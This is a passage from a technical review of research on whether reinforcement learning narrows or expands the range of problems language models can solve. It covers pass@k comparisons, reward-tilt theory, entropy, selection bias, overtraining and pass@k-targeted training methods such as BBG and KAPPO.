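Every model lost more questions than it gained. For ProRL-1.5B-v2 the gap is too large to be luck, since random variation between two equally good models would move about as many questions in each direction. But its base model had solved three-quarters of the questions, so RL could lose about three times as many as it could gain. RL lost 6.8% of the questions that the base model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had not. In mathematics alone it lost 4.4% and gained 6.6%. Total coverage shrank, but the raw counts understate how well RL found new solutions.

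The evidence from coding conflicts. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B stayed ahead of their starting model up to 1,024 samples. Wu and colleagues found both models nearly tied with it at 2,048 samples on one version of LiveCodeBench. Relative to the starting model, AceReason gained five problems and lost six, while Skywork gained five and lost seven.

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, had made the opposite claim, reporting that prolonged RL finds reasoning strategies that the base model cannot reach even with extensive sampling. *The Invisible Leash?* shares four authors with *ProRL*. The ProRL method periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the trained model. In the exact theory, each replacement allows another tilt. If one tilt multiplies the odds of a correct response by 9, seven in a row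 multiply them by nearly five million, provided that the model samples correct responses along the way.

Wu and colleagues found some support for the claim on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles. On boxnet, a planning task, an earlier ProRL model scored 9.7% with one sample, against 2.4% for the base model. With 16,384 samples, the scores were 49% and 35%, so the gap in percentage points roughly doubled instead of closing.

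On other puzzles, comparing the models after only a few tries can easily mislead. On one graph-colouring task, the base model solved nothing in two tries, while ProRL solved 98%. With 4,096 tries, the base model reached 90%. On a task that involves counting legs, ProRL solved 28% with one try and the base model solved 4%, but with 1,024 tries the base model solved 40% and ProRL solved 30%.

Even on boxnet, the reason for ProRL's lead is uncertain. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym and usually used the right answer format, whereas the base model often got it wrong. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted alternative formats, which should have removed some of this advantage. They also suggest that RL may have made the model better at combining steps it could already do separately. This would be another example of the compounding effect, and a real gain for anyone who needs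 the puzzle solved.

Wu and colleagues compared RL with supervised fine-tuning by training two models from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one to imitate solutions and the other with DAPO, an RL method. On Minerva, the RL-trained model solved 40.8% of questions with one sample, and the fine-tuned model solved 36.0%. With 256 samples, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2%, and the RL-trained model 55.2%. Relative to the base model at 256 samples, fine-tuning gained 28 questions and lost 18, while RL gained 12 and lost 34.

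The model's coverage could therefore have improved, but RL did not improve it. Imitation has an advantage over RL, however, because the solutions used for training can contain steps that the model would almost never sample. The result also varied by benchmark. On AIME 2024, the base and fine-tuned models both solved 63.3% of the problems with 256 samples, while the RL-trained model solved 66.7%.

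### Tasks that need tools

Mathematics may be an unfair test, since base models are trained on so much of it. Multi-turn tool use is less common in training text, so RL might have more to add there. *KARL* (2026), which trained search agents with RL, reports that the training went beyond sharpening.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in a wider comparison. It tested 14 pairs of base and post-trained models, with 3 to 35 billion parameters, up to 128 times per task on three agent benchmarks. The base models had help from a simple prompt and a more forgiving interface for calling tools. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the base version of Gemma-4-31B completed over 85% of tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the post-trained version. Post-training raised the share of tasks that the model always completed from zero to 26%,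 but it also raised the share that the model never completed from 12.4% to 44%. For the smallest Gemma-4 model, the base version did not overtake the post-trained version on WebShop within 128 attempts.

The "tax" in the title measures how much less a model gains from extra attempts after post-training. A model's gain is the average of pass@K − pass@k over every number of attempts k below the budget K, divided by 1 − pass@1. The tax is the base model's gain minus the post-trained model's. With a budget of 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

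However, a positive tax does not always mean lost coverage. Suppose a base model can solve 60% of tasks, each with a one-in-six chance per try, and a post-trained model can solve 70%, each with a six-in-seven chance. The post-trained model has better coverage, yet the tax is positive because extra tries help it less. The pass@k curves are more direct evidence of lost coverage, and they cross in most of the settings.

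The causes are also hard to separate. The models' developers have not fully disclosed their training recipes, which may include supervised fine-tuning and other methods besides RL. Oh and colleagues turned off the post-trained models' extended thinking for the main comparison, which may have lowered those models' performance. They did find a loss of coverage when they trained agents with RL on a single task domain. Adjusting the sampling temperature to each prompt's difficulty during training reduced this loss and improved both single-try accuracy and coverage. At least part of the loss therefore depends on how developers run RL.

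Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models that are small compared with those of frontier laboratories. Frontier systems solved open mathematical problems in 2026, but this doesn't by itself show that RL can reach answers a base model almost never gives. These systems may make a very large number of attempts, and a base model might also succeed occasionally with that many. To find out what RL contributed, researchers would need to sample from the same system's base model with the same budget, tools and checker. If the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, they would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success.

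## If reweighting cannot lower pass@k, why does it fall?

The reward tilt cannot explain the losses that Wu and colleagues counted, or the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found. An appendix to the revised *Invisible Leash* proves that an exact tilt never lowers a question's chance of success. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly with probability p, and write w for exp(1/β), the factor by which the tilt multiplies every correct response before rescaling. Since w is at least 1, the rescaling constant 1 − p + w·p is at most w, and so

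p′ = w·p / (1 − p + w·p) ≥ p,

1 − (1 − p′)ᵏ ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for every k.

If pass@k does not fall on any question, the average cannot fall either. This also holds without the KL penalty, because w then grows without limit and p′ approaches 1. A measured fall must therefore come from something the ideal tilt leaves out.

The table shows a base model on two questions, a training run that reproduces the usual pattern, and an exact tilt with w = 9.

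| | Success on question 1 | Success on question 2 | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Training run | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Exact tilt | 0.90 | 0.083 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The run and the tilt have the same effect on the first question. The theories have to explain why the run makes success on the second question 20 times less likely, when the tilt makes it about eight times as likely.

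Part of the fall could come from how researchers sample. The proof assumes that they draw responses directly from both distributions, but Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The top-p setting keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 95%. If training raises the top token's probability from 0.90 to 0.96 after the temperature adjustment, top-p sampling removes every alternative at that step.

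### Variety, entropy and coverage

A loss of variety among correct responses does not by itself lower pass@k, although researchers often call the fall in pass@k "diversity collapse". Suppose a model can produce ten correct solutions to a question, each with a probability of 3%, and training moves all of that probability to one of them. The chance of a correct response is still 30%, so pass@k is unchanged at every k.

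The first version of *The Invisible Leash?* conflated these ideas. It argued that a tilt could lower the probability of rare correct responses so much that the total probability of success fell, which the proof above rules out.

The first version also had a theorem that RLVR always reduces entropy, unless every response earns the same reward. Entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero when one response has all the probability. The proof relied on the equation

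entropy of π = entropy of π₀ − KL(π ‖ π₀),

which does not hold in general. The first term on the right should be the average of −log π₀(y) over responses from the trained model, and the proof averaged over responses from the base model instead.

The revision gives a counterexample. Suppose a question has one wrong response with probability 0.9 and one correct response with probability 0.1. A tilt with w = 9 makes them equally likely and raises entropy from 0.325 to 0.693. (The faulty equation would give an entropy of −0.19, but entropy cannot be negative.) A second tilt with w = 9 raises the probability of the correct response to 0.9 and lowers entropy back to 0.325. So on a hard question, an exact tilt first spreads the distribution out and then concentrates it.

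Wu and colleagues also measured entropy in real models, using 32 responses per question on five mathematics benchmarks. Token entropy is the average spread of the next-token distribution along a response, and answer entropy is the spread of the final answers among the 32 responses. The table gives averages before and after RL.

| RL-trained model | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
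| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5 → 65.4 |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0 → 61.3 |
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 69.2 → 75.2 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 69.2 → 74.7 |
| AceReason-14B | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 75.4 → 79.6 |

Answer entropy fell for every model on every benchmark, while token entropy rose for two models and fell for three. A model can therefore vary its wording more and still give less varied answers. The paper's first version suggested that longer reasoning might explain the rise in token entropy. That fits DAPO-32B, whose responses grew from about 1,400 to 5,000 tokens, but not ProRL, whose responses shrank from about 10,400 to 6,500.

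Lower answer entropy is weak evidence of lost coverage. If a model goes from answering a question correctly half the time to answering it correctly every time, its answer entropy falls to zero but it loses no coverage. Coverage falls when the model usually answers a question incorrectly and stops producing the rare correct answer. Entropy averaged over all questions cannot distinguish between these cases.

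### Rewards from a limited sample

Real training samples only some of the possible responses. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, study the consequences in a simple model of RL. The learner samples N responses from the base model and gives a reward of 1 to the correct ones and 0 to everything else, including correct responses it did not sample. It then moves to the exact tilt for these estimated rewards.

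A correct response y is rewarded only if it is sampled. In N samples, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − π₀(y))ᴺ, so responses with higher base probability are more likely to benefit. With 16 samples, a correct response with probability 0.10 has an 81% chance of appearing, compared with 28% for one with probability 0.02. Gai and colleagues call this selection bias. They also prove that if the learner finds every correct response, each one's gain is proportional to its base probability, which they call "reinforcement bias". These proportional gains preserve the ratios between correct responses, so the narrowing comes from selection bias.

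Suppose those two are the only correct responses and the sample contains only the likelier one. With w = 9, it rises from 0.10 to 0.50, while the other falls from 0.02 to 0.011. The first was five times as likely as the second and is now 45 times as likely. Yet the total chance of success has risen from 0.12 to 0.51. This is true in general. If the correct responses in the sample have a combined base probability of s, the chance of success changes by

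(w − 1) · s · (1 − p) / (1 − s + w·s),

which is never negative. Selection bias therefore predicts less variety, but no fall in pass@k on the questions used for training. It could still do harm elsewhere, if the neglected solution uses a method that some other question needs.

The experiments suggest that variety matters for coverage on test questions. Gai and colleagues modified GRPO's training signal so that less likely responses earn a larger bonus when correct and a larger penalty when wrong. Ordinary GRPO beat a base model by 9.5 points with one sample and by 0.7 points with 2,048, but trailed it by 3.8 points with 8,192. The modified version led by 12.7 points with one sample and still led by 1.6 points with 8,192. Each half of the change worked less well alone, so the extra variety among correct responses probably explains only part of the improvement.

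Encouraging variety among all responses, right and wrong, is less reliable. An entropy bonus that does this lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on a logic puzzle with an average of 1.5 distinct correct solutions per problem, and by 6.0% on mathematics problems with an average of 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target and problems have an average of 15.7 correct solutions. The comparison covers only four tasks, so it is at best weak evidence that the bonus works better when problems have more correct solutions.

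### Solved questions affect unsolved ones

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that are all wrong, so if questions did not affect one another, the model would keep answering each unsolved question as the base model does. The RL-trained model would then never solve fewer questions than the base model given the same number of attempts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) tested this on the training questions.

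They treated a training run as a way of sampling. A run that draws 16 responses per question in each epoch (a pass through the training set) has made 160 attempts at each question after ten epochs, so they compared it with 160 samples per question from the base model. They ran this comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, on the 7,500 training questions of MATH and on 3,840 harder ones. RL solved questions faster at first, but it slowed down and ended up solving fewer than the base model. It also produced fewer distinct answers on the questions it had not solved.

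Song and colleagues conclude that when a model concentrates on its successful answers to some questions, its answers to others also become less varied. The comparison of distinct answers is slightly uneven, because the trained and base models may leave different questions unsolved. The count of solved questions does not have this problem, and is hard to explain if questions are independent.

This kind of spillover can lower pass@k, and it could produce the drop in the two-question example. Suppose the second question needs a method that the base model tries 20% of the time and carries out correctly in 5% of those tries, for a success rate of 0.01. If training on the first question makes the model try that method only 1% of the time, the success rate falls to 0.0005. The tilt does not capture this because it treats each question separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of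 them. Spillover can also help, by making a useful method more common on questions the model has never solved.

If narrowing is the problem, rewarding unusual answers should help. This is feasible in mathematics because the base model gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers per question on average, even over many samples. Song and colleagues first added a bonus for answers that had rarely appeared. The model solved more of its training questions, but test results did not improve consistently. Two refinements worked better, one that also penalises answers that have appeared often and one that penalises repeated answers within the current batch. Both beat ordinary GRPO on nearly every test measure, with up to 32 samples per question.

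### More practice on questions already solved

In the same experiments, ordinary RL left Llama worse overall after 700 steps than after 100. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most training updates cannot raise pass@k at large k and may lower it. If a question yields one correct response in eight, the natural estimate of its success rate is 1/8. Its pass@256 would then be 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is only about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1, so more training on that question could hardly raise it.

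The estimate is rough because a question with a true success rate of 0.001, and so a pass@256 of only 23%, will occasionally yield a success in eight tries. Chen and colleagues allow for this by averaging over the success rates that could have produced the observed result. For k = 256, the expected benefit from a small increase in the success rate is still about 32 times as large when none of the eight tries succeeds as when one does.

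They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs, with eight responses per question. The share of training questions with seven or eight correct responses grew from 16% to 64%. After the fifth epoch, success on the training questions kept rising, from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on MATH500 stayed at about 72%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

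The saturation argument explains why these updates do not help, but not why they do harm. Training on a solved question makes success on that question more likely, so it can lower pass@k only by changing the model's behaviour on other questions. The overtraining explanation therefore depends on the spillover that Song and colleagues describe. It adds that the spillover does harm with no offsetting benefit when the question is already solved.

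Chen and colleagues tested this by restricting updates to questions with a given number of successes. Training only on questions with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on harder benchmarks. Training on questions with more successes tended to lower it, increasingly so as the number of successes grew. Their method gives each wrong response a score of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so unlike in GRPO, a group with only wrong responses still produces an update. That update only makes the sampled wrong responses less likely.

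Some questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other questions stopped being solvable. Part of this change is probably sampling luck.

Their practical method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each question by how much it could still add to pass@k and skips those that could add almost nothing. It also gives less weight to positive rewards. The table compares BBG's pass@256, in per cent, with that of REINFORCE, a standard RL algorithm.

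| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

On three of the four benchmarks, BBG does little more than prevent the loss. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is three questions out of 30. BBG's single-try accuracy is somewhat lower than GRPO's, at 75.6% against 77.5% on MATH500. With a method that puts more weight on penalising wrong responses, stopping after five epochs instead of 20 also raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%. All of these runs used one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

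### Training for pass@k

A more direct remedy is to make pass@k the training objective. Matrenok and colleagues worked out the exact optimum of pass@k with a KL penalty. If a question's success rate is p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. Every correct response to that question is therefore worth this amount, and the optimum is an ordinary reward tilt with the reward multiplied by

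k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹,

where p* is the success rate of the optimal model itself. At k = 4 the multiplier is 2.9 if p* is 0.1 and 0.004 if p* is 0.9. It drops below 1 once p* passes about 0.37. Dividing the KL penalty by the same number has the same effect, so training for pass@k amounts to holding the model close to the base model on easy questions and letting it move further on hard ones.

Because p* appears in its own formula, it has to satisfy

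k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹ = β · log[ p*(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p*)) ],

where p₀ is the base model's success rate. The left side falls as p* grows and the right side rises, so there is exactly one solution. With β = 0.5 and k = 4, two questions come out as follows.

| | Base model | Optimum for pass@1 | Optimum for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on easier question | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Success on harder question | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
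| Mean pass@1 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Mean pass@4 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

Neither optimum lowers pass@k on either question, consistent with the proof. In the exact theory, pass@k doesn't fall, so training for it only shifts effort towards harder questions. In practice, it may also prevent a fall, because it weakens the updates on easy questions, which Chen and colleagues identify as the cause. Their weighting starts from the same expression, k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, but they re-estimate p from each group of responses during training.

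Matrenok and colleagues built a method, KAPPO, from their result. Before training, KAPPO samples the base model to estimate p₀ for each question, solves the equation for p*, and fixes the multipliers. Training then uses an existing algorithm and can work with single responses, whereas earlier methods need a group of responses to score each attempt at pass@k. In experiments with several RL algorithms on mathematics and code, choosing k directly controlled sharpening. KAPPO also matched a method that optimises pass@k directly on groups of responses, while sampling only a fraction as many responses.

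Earlier methods of this type have had mixed results. Gai and colleagues tested one, GR-PKPO, which slightly improved pass@64 in mathematics but lowered pass@1. On Countdown, its training collapsed. KAPPO avoids scoring responses in groups, but it cannot help with questions that the model never answers correctly during training, because the rewards it multiplies are then all zero.
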